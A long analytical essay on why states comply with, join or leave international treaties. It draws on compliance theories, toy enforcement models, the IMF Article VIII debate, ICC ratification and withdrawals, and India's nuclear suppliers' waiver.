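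Downs and colleagues have difficulty measuring depth because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. They admit that their estimates are crude, and a determined defender of their theory could call any treaty that succeeded with little enforcement shallow. At the end of the Cold War, for instance, arms treaties required large cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues count these treaties as deep, but add that the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they appear. They propose using the situation when states signed, or the trend before it, as a baseline, which at least lets a critic check the estimate. They also concede that technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but defend enforcement on the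 grounds that governments know better how to use it than how to use those other influences.

### When a bad reputation costs nothing

A state may also comply because breaking a promise makes its next one less credible. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) sets out a simple model of this. States with a good reputation can get more in negotiations because others trust them to deliver. Observers expect such a state to comply unless it would gain more than some amount X by violating. For a state with a bad reputation, the threshold is a smaller amount, Y. Observers know roughly what each state would gain by violating, and they change their opinion of a state only when its conduct surprises them.

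Some compliance therefore earns a state no credit. Iceland would gain nothing by promising not to invade Lesotho, because it was never going to. Some violations also do no damage. If civil war keeps a state's environmental officials out of half its territory, other states expect it to miss its targets and don't think worse of its promises when it does.

Reputation can only partly replace formal penalties where a veto blocks them. Governments need no vote to distrust each other, but protection from penalties makes violation more profitable, and observers know it. If a protected state would lose more than X by complying, observers already expect it to violate, so it loses no reputation when it does. An ordinary state that complies under a credible threat of punishment gains no reputation either, because it had no reason to violate. Reputation can still restrain a protected state that would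 lose less than X by complying, especially if that state expects to need many more agreements. But once impunity has become normal, reputation adds little.

Guzman was answering Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner's sceptical book *The Limits of International Law* (2005), which borrows George Downs and Michael Jones's objection that a state has several reputations, so one that breaks environmental treaties may still be trusted on trade. Guzman accepts this but says it only confines reputation's effect to each field, and the state still has a strong reason to protect its good name in trade. That is a fair defence of reputation in general, but it also means that a state with a poor record in one field has little reputation left to lose there. Other states may therefore have to rely on penalties in the field where it violates most.

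Reputation explains compliance less well in security matters. Scholars usually measure reputational loss as exclusion from future treaties, which, according to *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, might suggest that international law is powerless when the stakes are that high. The article proposes that a violation can also harm a state's reputation by marking it as a security threat. The violator's allies would probably be slow to see it that way, so this harm would also be uneven. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, a review of Guzman's later work, concludes that explaining why states join human rights treaties requires a broader idea of reputation than his. For example, a government may want to look respectable to voters or donors who are not potential treaty partners.

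### Legitimacy and consistent application

The theories of depth and reputation assume that states calculate their advantage. Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, thought this account was incomplete. His 1988 article *Legitimacy in the International System* begins with the observation that most states follow international rules much of the time, even though there is very little coercion behind them. He explains this by arguing that states feel a pull towards rules they regard as legitimate.

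In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, Franck defines legitimacy as the quality that leads people to believe a rule is fair because it was made and applied by the right process. He builds on Tom Tyler's study of American communities, which found that people obey an authority they consider entitled to give orders, whatever their risk of punishment. Franck gives four indicators of a rule's legitimacy. Determinacy is the clarity of the text. Symbolic validation is the ritual and pedigree that mark a rule as authoritative. Coherence requires treating like cases alike unless a principle justifies the difference. Adherence is a rule's connection to the community's wider rules about how to make law.

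In Franck's theory, selective enforcement makes a rule less coherent and should therefore weaken its pull on every state, including states that nobody has punished or exempted. A government may stop respecting a rule because it has seen another government get away with breaking it, even though its own chance of being penalized has not changed. Downs and colleagues predict otherwise, because in their model a state cares only about its own expected penalty. The reason for treating states differently also matters. Lighter climate duties for poor countries need not damage legitimacy if the parties accept the principle behind them, but an exemption for an ally probably will.

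Guzman excludes legitimacy from his model. He says that no coherent alternative to the rational model can generate predictions, though he does not claim to have shown that legitimacy has no effect. This is a serious worry, because an analyst who infers legitimacy from compliance and then uses it to explain compliance has explained nothing. Franck's indicators avoid this circularity because an outsider can judge whether a text is clear and whether a body has treated similar cases alike before seeing who complies. However, the indicators do not measure how much a given inconsistency matters, and governments may not respond to unfairness as Tyler's citizens did.

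Franck's example from Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice suggests that wanting to stay within a plausible reading of the law affected how a powerful state resisted the court, but did not make it submit. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction except over "domestic" matters, and had kept the right to decide what was domestic. Its lawyers could have invoked this reservation to end the case, but they looked for other arguments instead. Franck presents this as the effect of a clear term, which a government is reluctant to stretch in public. Yet when the court rejected the other arguments, the United States withdrew from the proceedings.

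### Courts and groups at home

A government may also face enforcement from its own judges and citizens. In a 1998 review of compliance theories, Simmons noted that research linking a state's form of government to its compliance often rests on ideas about liberal principles and the rule of law. Her later work on human rights treaties focused more on the people who use them at home. Lawyers can cite a ratified treaty in court, and campaigners can demand that the government keep its public promise.

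Domestic courts can enforce a treaty without the Security Council. The European Union's predecessor is the clearest case, since its law became part of its member states' domestic law. Downs and colleagues count this as enforcement, and it helps explain how the members could make such deep commitments. A government in such a system may lose in its own courts even if it has powerful allies abroad.

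Domestic enforcement would therefore reduce the impunity of a powerful state with independent judges and free campaign groups much more than that of a powerful state without them. A treaty that relied on it would bind its more law-governed parties more tightly than the rest, so enforcement would still be unequal, though in a different way. No foreign government would have chosen this inequality, but a party that loses in its own courts while a rival ignores the same rule may not care what caused it.

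Domestic groups can also push a government towards violation. In Downs and colleagues' account of trade, protectionist industries sometimes offer politicians more than they will lose from voters at the next election. Leaders expect this, so they set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when the pressure is greatest. Courts don't always prevent violations. Chayes and Chayes doubt that democracies are more law-abiding, and cite a 1972 American ruling that Congress can denounce treaties and the other branches cannot stop it.

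Human rights treaties are the best reply, because few foreign governments gain much by enforcing them and most of the pressure has to come from inside the country. Chayes and Chayes credit these treaties with helping to set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe, though they do not test the claim. Even if they are right, the argument predicts better compliance only where the people who want it have enough freedom to organise and some chance of winning.

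### A model of complying and joining

These theories can share a single model if each supplies one part of it. A state complies if

gain from violating < (penalty chance × penalty) + lost cooperation + weight of legitimacy

Lost cooperation is what the state would lose if others trusted it less or stopped cooperating in return. The weight of legitimacy is what the state would give up to comply with a rule it respects. Separately, a state joins or stays in a treaty if membership is worth more to it than its outside option, meaning what it can expect as a non-member.

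A deeper treaty raises the left side of the compliance condition because a state has more to gain by violating demanding terms. An independent domestic court raises the chance of a penalty, even if the state's allies can block enforcement abroad. Damage to reputation counts as lost cooperation, and it falls to zero when everyone already expects the violation. The condition does not apply to the violations that interest Chayes and Chayes most, because a state that cannot comply, or honestly misreads the text, is not weighing the gains from violating against the losses.

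Franck's theory matters most when enforcement is weak. Suppose a state would gain 4 by violating and faces a 0.35 chance of a penalty of 10. The expected penalty of 3.5 is not enough to deter it. If it also gives legitimacy a weight of 1, the total rises to 4.5 and it complies. If it then sees others go unpunished and that weight falls to 0.4, the total drops to 3.9 and it violates, although its own chance of being penalized has not changed. At a penalty chance of 0.6, the expected penalty of 6 would deter it even if it gave legitimacy no weight. Evidence such as experiments on unequal punishment is needed to show how far the weight actually falls.

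### Ten states and two exemptions

An invented treaty has ten parties. Each would save 4 by violating it and lose 10 if penalized. Each complying state gives every other party a benefit worth 1. Every party's outside option is worth 3.5. Lost cooperation and legitimacy both start at zero to isolate the effect of penalties.

If every state has a penalty chance of 0.5, a violator would save 4 but expect to lose 5, so all ten states comply. Each receives 9 from the others and gives up 4 to comply, for a net gain of 5. If two powerful states instead have a penalty chance of 0.05 and the other eight have 0.6125, the ten chances still add up to 5, so the overall enforcement effort is the same.

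| | Even: each of the ten | Uneven: each of the eight | Uneven: each of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty chance | 0.5 | 0.6125 | 0.05 |
| Expected penalty for violating | 5 | 6.125 | 0.5 |
| Choice | Complies | Complies | Violates |
| Benefit from compliers | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Cost of complying, or expected penalty | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Net value of membership | 5 | 3 | 7.5 |

The eight ordinary states were already complying, so deterring them more strongly gains nothing. They lose the benefits that the two powerful states used to provide. Membership is now worth 3 to them and leaving is worth 3.5, so they prefer to leave. Each departure lowers the value of membership for those who remain, to only 2 after the first. Once all eight have left, the two powerful states have nobody to exploit and would also do better outside.

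A study that measured only compliance among ordinary parties would miss the problem, because all eight comply until the day they leave. The example therefore suggests studying membership as well as violations, for example through statistical tests of who ratifies treaties.

The ordinary states leave because the powerful states' violations have made the treaty less valuable, not out of resentment. If the two powerful states had complied despite their immunity, each party would still net 5 and none would want to leave, even though the chances of being penalized would be just as unequal. The powerful states would comply only if reputation, legitimacy or other pressures added at least 3.5 to the 0.5 that each expects to lose in penalties. Any resentment would make the ordinary states quicker to leave.

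Selective enforcement breaks up this treaty only when the outside option is between 3 and 5. Below 3, the eight would stay despite the violations. Above 5, no state would have joined, even if enforcement were equal. A small country that depends on access to a large market may have an outside option well below 3, so it may stay in the treaty even if it considers the treaty unfair.

The number of violators also matters. With one powerful violator instead of two, the nine compliers would each net 4 and stay. Chayes and Chayes likewise expect treaties to survive some violation before reaching a tipping point. A treaty can reach that point sooner when the violator is more important. If one state's compliance supplied 2 of the 9 units that an ordinary party receives, its violation alone would cut that party's net value to 3 and make it leave.

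The collapse also assumes that the powerful states do not look ahead. Suppose each understands that a second violation would destroy the treaty and leave it with the outside option of 3.5. Each then does better to comply and net 4 if the other powerful state is already violating, but to violate and net 8.5 if the other is complying. Each wants to be the only exempt state, and the treaty can survive if they settle which of them it will be. It may still fail if each expects the other to comply.

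Finally, the example assumes that only parties enjoy the benefits. This is roughly true of a trade agreement, whose members can withhold market access from outsiders, but not of a public good such as the ozone layer. If outsiders received the same benefits, a state could leave the evenly enforced treaty, save the 4 it spent on complying, and still collect 9 from the others, so enforcing the treaty evenly would not keep states in it. Downs points out that cooperation on public goods often requires linkage, in which the parties withhold the benefits of another agreement, such as one on trade, from a state that does not cooperate.

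### The case for concentrating enforcement

Enforcing a rule evenly is not always the best way to get compliance. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. Drivers on American interstate highways averaged perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and police rarely stopped anyone within that margin. In practice, the authorities aimed to keep speeding within acceptable bounds. Economists who study police crackdowns, including Edward Lazear and, in separate work, Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd, show that when there are too few police to deter everyone, concentrating them on some roads or groups can prevent more offences than spreading them evenly.

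The ten-state treaty shows why. Suppose the ten states' chances of being penalized can add up to only 3. If enforcers spread these chances evenly, each state has a 0.3 chance of being penalized and an expected penalty of 3. Violating saves 4, so no state complies. If the enforcers instead ignore three states and announce that they will watch the other seven, each of the seven has a chance of about 0.43 and an expected penalty of about 4.3. That is more than violating saves, so all seven comply.

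The effect of selective enforcement depends on whether the enforcers have enough capacity to deter every state. In this example, deterring one state takes a penalty chance just above 0.4, so deterring all ten takes chances that add up to just above 4. If the enforcers have a total of 5 to distribute, they can deter all ten, and exempting two states wastes some of that capacity. If they have only 3, dividing it evenly gives each state a 0.3 chance of being penalized, which deters none of them.

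The advantage of concentration also depends on every state having the same gain from violating. If gains were spread evenly between 0 and 8, a penalty chance of 0.3 would deter the states with gains below 3, which is 3.75 states on average. Watching only seven states would deter a larger share of those seven, but the average would still be 3.75 states. The seven must also know that they are being watched. If the crackdown were secret, each state would estimate its chance of a penalty at the average of 0.3, which deters nobody when every gain is 4.

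States can leave a treaty, whereas drivers cannot easily leave the country whose police are watching them. Each of the seven compliers receives 6 from the others and gives up 4 by complying, so it nets 2, less than the 3.5 it would get by leaving. Each of the three ignored states nets 7. The crackdown therefore gets seven states to comply but then drives them out of the treaty. It would succeed if states got less than 2 by leaving. Enforcing equally against all members would also fail, because none would comply, so each would receive no benefits and expect to lose 3 in penalties.

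A public lottery would help with the exit problem. If the enforcers drew the seven states afresh each year, a state would have a 70% chance of netting 2 and a 30% chance of netting 7. Its expected value would be 3.5, the same as the outside option, so it would stay if the outside option were even slightly worse. The seven states drawn in a given year would still want to leave at once, but a notice period longer than a year would prevent them from leaving before their turn ended.

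A lottery written into the treaty would not be selective enforcement, because the treaty would provide for the difference in treatment. Unlike a veto, it would not protect the same states every year. If some violations did much more harm than others, a sensible crackdown would monitor the most harmful violators first rather than leave out states at random. In many treaties, these violators would include the powerful states that existing arrangements exempt.

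## Deciding whether to join

Before joining a treaty, a government can consider how others are likely to enforce the treaty against it. Expected enforcement can therefore affect which states join, before anyone has violated the treaty. A state that stays out for fear of punishment never appears in the record of violations, so a study of only the treaty's parties will miss it.

### What membership costs

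A party tempted to violate the treaty can comply and give up the gain, or violate and risk a penalty. By joining, it therefore loses whichever is smaller, the gain or the expected penalty. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, a penalty is 10, and membership is worth 3 more than staying outside, before subtracting that loss.

| States | Gain from violating | Penalty chance | Cost of membership | Decision |
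|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 already complying | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Join and comply |
| 10 mildly tempted | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | Join and comply |
| 10 protected | 6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Join and violate |
| 30 exposed | 6 | 0.5 | 5 | Stay out |

The exposed states are no more tempted than the protected ones. They stay out because they expect others to punish them.

In this world, 60 of the 70 parties (86%) behave as the treaty requires, and none of the 30 outsiders do. The treaty changed the conduct of only the 10 mildly tempted states, or 14% of the parties. A researcher who credited the treaty with the whole difference of 86 percentage points between the two groups would exaggerate its effect sixfold, mainly because 50 of the parties would have behaved the same way without it.

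Selective enforcement distorts the comparison in the other direction. If the protected states had faced the same chance of a penalty as everyone else, membership would have left them 5 worse off and they would have stayed out. The 60 remaining parties would all have complied, and the compliance rate would have risen from 86% to 100% even though no state had changed its conduct.

Some states that don't join a treaty still follow its rules, so the treaty is stronger than its membership suggests. Kreps and Arend (2006), in *Why States Follow the Rules*, give the example of the Law of the Sea Convention. The United States declined to sign it in 1982 because of its rules on seabed mining, but announced in 1983 that it would follow the provisions on navigation and overflight.

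### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists' longest debate about this problem concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and oversees the system of international payments. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. Simmons (2000) explains in *International Law and State Behavior* that the IMF can deny loans to violators but has rarely done so, partly because members that vote for punishment may fear the same treatment later. The case therefore provides little evidence about fear of punishment, but it shows how much the choice to join can distort a comparison between members that accepted Article VIII and those that did not.

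Simmons argued that governments accept Article VIII to convince investors that they will not restrict payments, and then comply to protect their reputation. A country was more likely to accept if others in its region had done so, and less likely if it was borrowing from the IMF. After allowing for economic conditions, she estimated that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

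von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because of the commitment or because of the conditions that led them to make it. She used Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, and the others did so in 76%. However, much of the change came before acceptance. In roughly the last four years before countries signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. IMF officials usually persuaded a government to remove its restrictions first, and only then urged it to sign.

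Simmons had controlled for measurable influences such as growth and reserves, but a government's enthusiasm for open markets is hard to measure, and it could lead a country both to sign and to stay open. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, one for who signs, one for when signatories restrict payments and one for when non-signatories do. If countries that sign unexpectedly also restrict unexpectedly little, some unmeasured factor is probably driving both decisions. She found such a correlation, of −0.53, among signatories. After allowing for it, she estimated that signing cut the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had removed them, and by almost nothing after that. In her view, Article VIII mainly screens states, because the effort of qualifying keeps out those that would not comply.

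Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. A government that signs in good faith may be tempted to violate the treaty in a later crisis, and its commitment can still restrain it. They also argued that some governments may remove restrictions because they intend to sign, so the treaty is partly responsible for the improvement before signing. Von Stein had anticipated this point. If governments were building a reputation to use after signing, she wrote, their compliance should not have declined afterwards, yet restrictions were more common in later years than in the year of signature.

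Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's first equation included a variable that was switched on in every year after a country signed and in no other year. The variable therefore predicted signing perfectly, and a model of this type then has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model assuming no hidden factor, and the estimated effect in the first year was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 when they allowed for one. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions.

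They then tried matching. For each country that signed, they looked for a similar country that had not signed and had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They also matched on signs of enthusiasm for open markets, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the trade regime. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories had a suitable match, depending on how the researchers filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1 points. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences between countries.

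Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, concluded that both sides were partly right. They first tested the methods on simulated data with a known effect and a hidden factor. Matching estimates were off by at least 40%, while estimates from their own model, which allows for hidden factors with looser assumptions than von Stein's, were off by at most 7%. Using the real data, they estimated that signing had an effect of 5.9 points for the countries that signed, which lasted about a decade, and would have had an effect of 10.5 points for those that did not. They take this as evidence of screening, since the countries that stayed out would have had to change more.

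Article VIII probably restrains governments a little, but estimates of how much depend heavily on the method. Even Simmons's estimate of 27 points is only about half of the 50-point gap between signatories and non-signatories, so by any of these estimates, simply comparing the two groups would greatly overstate the effect.

### Who joined the International Criminal Court

The effect of fear of punishment should be easier to see in decisions to join the ICC, because the court can imprison a country's leaders. The Rome Statute allows no reservations and gives heads of state no immunity. The prosecutor can also open a case without a government's request. Yet more than half of the world's states joined within eight years of the first ratification in 1999.

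In *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, Simmons and Danner (2010) accept that many peaceful countries, such as those in Scandinavia, see no risk in joining because they expect never to have a national on trial. Other governments may join in the hope that the court will prosecute their opponents, but Simmons and Danner think this is at most part of the explanation. They found that autocracies with few checks on their leaders and a recent civil war had joined in surprising numbers. Other things being equal, they were more likely to join than democracies with a similar history of conflict.

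Their explanation is that such a government has trouble making its promises believable. If it offers to stop committing atrocities, rebels have little reason to trust it, because no domestic court could hold it to its word. Joining the ICC exposes its leaders to prosecution if it breaks the promise. A democracy with working courts has other ways to reassure its opponents, so it gains less from joining. Fear of punishment is therefore a reason to join, at least for a government that wants to bind itself to its promises.

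Chapman and Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that democracies with little internal violence were the most likely to join, while non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to stay out. They call this a "participation problem", because the court needs members but the states with the most to fear from it avoid joining. Both studies predict that peaceful countries will join, but they differ on violent autocracies. That group is fairly small, so the result may depend on how researchers measure violence or the strength of a legal system.

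A violent autocracy might also join because it expects selective enforcement in its favour. Uganda's government referred the crimes of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, to the court. Simmons and Danner point out that a government can refer only a whole situation, not just its enemies' part in it, and that the prosecutor promised to look at all crimes in northern Uganda. But the arrest warrants that followed named only rebel commanders. A government that foresaw this would have risked little by joining, like the protected states in the invented example, so its ratification would not show that it had constrained itself.

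Governments' behaviour after joining could help to separate these explanations. Simmons and Danner report that ratification was associated with tentative steps towards less violence in the countries that had most difficulty making credible promises. That fits their theory better than the idea that governments joined expecting protection. However, a government already looking for a way out of a war may be more likely both to join and to reduce violence, the same problem von Stein raised about Article VIII. Chapman and Chaudoin's pattern is closer to what we would expect if the burdens of membership deterred governments from joining, so hand-tying is better treated as a possible motive for some governments than as the general rule. Governments can also misjudge these burdens, and some have since decided to leave the court.

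### India's nuclear waiver

A state that dislikes a treaty's terms may be able to get some of the treaty's benefits without joining. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

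India called this division discriminatory and never joined. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The test led the main exporters of nuclear technology to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules. From 1992 the group required any buyer other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India would not accept them on its military facilities, so staying outside the NPT now excluded it from most nuclear trade.

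In September 2008 the group waived the rule for India at the request of the United States, which wanted closer ties with India and a share of its nuclear market. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to put the civilian ones under safeguards. It also repeated its voluntary pledge not to test. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland held out for an automatic end to trade if India tested again, a ban on selling it technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and regular reviews. They gave way under heavy American pressure, and the final text provided for consultations but no automatic cut-off.

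The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver made staying outside the NPT more attractive for India. It was not selective enforcement of the treaty, because India had never accepted its obligations. Critics feared that other states would conclude that they too could build weapons, wait and regain access to nuclear trade.

No party has cited India's waiver as a reason for leaving the NPT. The clearest changes in behaviour were among exporters. In 2014, Australia, which had refused to sell uranium to countries outside the treaty, signed an agreement to supply India. China went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty. It said they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Many observers thought the waiver had made this harder to oppose, but China had its own reasons to help Pakistan and might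 have built the reactors anyway. Pakistan asked for a similar waiver without success. It also cited India's waiver when it blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, although it had long worried about India's larger stockpile.

In 2011 the group made NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, which gave the six part of what they had wanted. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China and several other members withheld consent.

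A non-nuclear party to the NPT had little reason to expect that it would receive a waiver like India's if it left. India had a huge market and strategic value to the United States, and it had broken no promise under the treaty because it had never joined. North Korea did join, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested nuclear weapons, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on it. The waiver made staying outside the treaty more attractive for one unusual state, so the fact that no party left in response does not show that governments would tolerate an exemption open to many.

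### The American exemption agreements

Staying outside the ICC did not fully protect the United States, because the court can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. From 2002, the United States therefore asked other governments, both members and non-members, to sign agreements not to hand Americans over to the court without US consent. It cited a clause in the Rome Statute under which the court respects certain existing agreements between states. The European Union and many lawyers replied that the clause did not permit such broad exemptions.

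The United States backed the request with a 2002 law that cut off military aid to parties that refused, and a later law extended the threat to some economic aid. The penalty was itself uneven, since the 2002 law exempted NATO members and several other allies and let the president waive the cuts for others. More than 100 governments signed, but Brazil, Kenya and South Africa were among those that refused and lost aid.

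Judith Kelley's 2007 article *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* used these requests to study how firmly states kept to the Rome Statute. The United States had made it harder to honour the treaty by asking governments for something that many believed would violate it. Kelley found that governments which supported the court were more likely to refuse, as one would expect. But so were parties with a strong rule of law at home, which she took as evidence that some governments value keeping a promise for its own sake.

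Refusing to sign the agreement is better evidence of commitment than a high compliance rate, because a government that refused could lose money. The selection problem remains, since a government that respects law may be more likely both to join the court and to refuse the agreement. Domestic courts and parliaments could also have made signing difficult, whatever leaders believed about keeping promises.

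The threat also hurt the United States, whose commanders complained that the cuts were weakening their ties with foreign armed forces. The United States lifted the restrictions on military aid between 2006 and 2008. Governments that had refused to sign therefore no longer faced much of the penalty, but most of those that signed had already given the United States the exemption it wanted.

### Strong enforcement or wide membership

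Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, describes two shortages in treaty law. A "compliance deficit" arises because few bodies can punish violators, and a "participation deficit" arises because no state has to join. Stronger enforcement can improve compliance but discourage states from joining. The example of the 100 invented states illustrates this if every state now faces the same chance of a penalty.

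| Penalty chance | Members | Members that comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 |

When the chance of a penalty is 0.25, the mildly tempted states comply, while the 40 strongly tempted states join, violate and accept the risk. Doubling that chance drives those 40 out without making any other state comply. If some states would gain between 2.5 and 3 by violating, the higher chance would make them comply, and this benefit would have to be weighed against the loss of members. Keeping the 40 violators in the treaty may also be worthwhile if membership makes them report their activities or admit inspectors.

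All 100 states would join and comply only if the chance of a penalty were above 0.6 and membership were worth more than 6. Strong penalties are therefore compatible with wide membership if staying outside is unattractive enough, and trade bans against non-parties are meant to make it so. Another way to widen participation is to bind states without their consent. Security Council resolutions on peace and security can do this, and some amendments to the IMF's treaty bind every member once three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, have approved them. Helfer warns that a state is more likely to break a rule it never accepted, but argues that this risk is small where states would want to comply once others do.

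The terms of a treaty depend heavily on the states that can refuse to join and still do well. Bromund (2018), in *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement*, quotes a hypothesis by the political scientists Jon Hovi and Tora Skodvin that the United States is most likely to support international enforcement when it would change other countries' behaviour a great deal and American behaviour very little. Of the five agreements they considered, the United States backed enforcement in the WTO, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It opposed the ICC and the Kyoto Protocol, which would have required large cuts in American greenhouse gas emissions.

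Bromund, a critic of the ICC writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, accepts that costs and benefits matter but doubts they explain everything. All five agreements date from the end of the Cold War or the 1990s, so the pattern may be specific to a period when the United States was unusually powerful. He also thinks Americans tend to see treaties as contracts, which lapse when one side cheats, and so distrust outside enforcement except in commercial matters. He argues that WTO enforcement is easier for a powerful country to accept because the WTO mostly arbitrates and leaves the winner to retaliate.

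Five agreements are too few to choose between these explanations, and a researcher who already knows which agreements the United States supported may describe the costs in a way that matches. But the hypothesis fits the later history of the WTO. The United States supported binding rulings when it expected them to open foreign markets, and it began to block the appointment of judges after the WTO ruled against its own policies.

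## Deciding to leave: the International Criminal Court

A government that has joined a treaty can reconsider its membership after seeing how others enforce it. Between October 2016 and November 2026, 12 members of the ICC notified the United Nations that they would leave, and most of those that gave a reason said the court was biased or political. Only Burundi and the Philippines have left. South Africa, The Gambia and Hungary cancelled their notices, and the other seven remain members until 2027.

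### Three routes to a case

The Rome Statute gives the court three ways to take up a "situation", meaning a conflict or episode of violence that may produce several criminal cases. A member state can refer a situation to the prosecutor, including one on its own territory. The Security Council can refer one anywhere. The prosecutor can also open an investigation without a referral, but needs the judges' permission. Unless the Council made the referral, the crimes must have taken place in a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction, or the suspect must be a national of such a state.

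Every investigation before January 2016, when the judges approved one in Georgia, was in Africa. By 2026 the court had investigated nine African countries.

| Route | African countries |
|---|---|
| Referral by the country's own government | Uganda, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Central African Republic, Mali |
| Referral by the Security Council | Sudan (Darfur), Libya |
| Prosecutor's own initiative | Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, Burundi |

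Steinberg (2024), in *Politics and Justice at the International Criminal Court*, attributes the early pattern to a cautious reading of these rules. Mass atrocities are more likely in poor or failing states than in stable European ones, and many African states with recent wars had joined the court. Atrocities at least as grave were taking place in Syria, Iraq, Myanmar and China, but none of these states had joined, and permanent members of the Security Council blocked referrals that might have put their own nationals or allies on trial.

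The UN Security Council referred Libya to the court but not Syria. Its referrals of Darfur and Libya also barred the court from prosecuting nationals of other non-member states who served there in authorised operations. The Rome Statute makes no such distinction between suspects, so the charge of selective enforcement is stronger against the Council than against the court.

Comparing African members with members elsewhere is a fairer test of whether the prosecutor enforces selectively. Colombia joined in the court's first years, during a long war. Prosecutors examined it for 17 years without opening an investigation, and closed the file in 2021 out of deference to Colombian courts. In Kenya, the prosecutor asked to investigate less than two years after the election violence of 2007–08 began, once parliament had failed to create a special tribunal. The state of each country's domestic proceedings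 can justify this difference, but the prosecutor gave Colombia far more time to conduct them.

The court's prosecutors took more than a decade to request an investigation in Afghanistan, which the judges allowed in 2020. Later that year, the first Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda. In 2021 her successor, Karim Khan, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give low priority to alleged crimes by American forces. He cited limited resources and the scale of the crimes attributed to the two groups. The treaty allows both reasons, and the Biden administration had already lifted the sanctions, but a government that suspected the court of sparing the powerful would probably not have been reassured.

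### The charge of bias and the replies

In its notice of withdrawal, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chad* (2026), Chad accused the court of selective enforcement. It counted 13 investigations, nine of them in Africa. Of the seven people the court was holding in May 2026, six faced charges in African cases.

Chad's figure of four is too low. DW's *Why do most African countries stay with the ICC?* (2026) lists active investigations in Afghanistan, the Palestinian territories, Venezuela, the Philippines and Ukraine. Steinberg adds Georgia and the treatment of people driven from Myanmar into Bangladesh, which makes seven. Alice Banens of Amnesty International told DW in August 2026 that more active investigations were now outside Africa than inside it. Africa can still have the larger total over the court's history, because prosecutors have finished investigating several older situations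 there, including Kenya and Uganda.

The figures on prisoners are harder to rebut. Suspects suffer relatively little from an investigation or a warrant until they are arrested. The court has issued warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, but neither is in custody. Its enforcement has become more even in investigations and warrants, which it controls, but much less so in arrests, which depend on governments.

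Another common reply, which Attila Kisla of the Southern Africa Litigation Centre made to DW, is that African governments asked for many of the early cases. Four of the nine countries in the table did invite the court in. But the cases that most angered African leaders came from the Council's referrals and the prosecutor's own initiative. The referrals led to warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The prosecutor's initiative led to charges against Uhuru Kenyatta, who became president of Kenya while the case was pending. A government can ask the court to pursue rebels without agreeing that it should pursue presidents. Kisla also accepts that the lack of significant proceedings against people from powerful or Western states has hurt the court's image.

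### The first departures

A member can leave the ICC by giving a year's notice, and needs no reason. It remains liable for crimes committed while it was a member. The table shows what the court was doing about each state when that state gave notice. A preliminary examination is the prosecutor's check on whether there are grounds to investigate.

| State | Notice | Court's involvement at the time | Outcome |
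|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19 October 2016 | Dispute over failure to arrest a visitor | Cancelled March 2017 |
| Burundi | 27 October 2016 | Preliminary examination | Left 27 October 2017 |
| The Gambia | 10 November 2016 | None public | Cancelled February 2017 |
| Philippines | 17 March 2018 | Preliminary examination | Left 17 March 2019 |
| Hungary | 2 June 2025 | Dispute over failure to arrest a visitor | Cancelled 29 May 2026 |
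| Niger | 18 June 2026 | None public | Due to leave June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | None public | Due to leave June 2027 |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | Investigation | Due to leave June 2027 |
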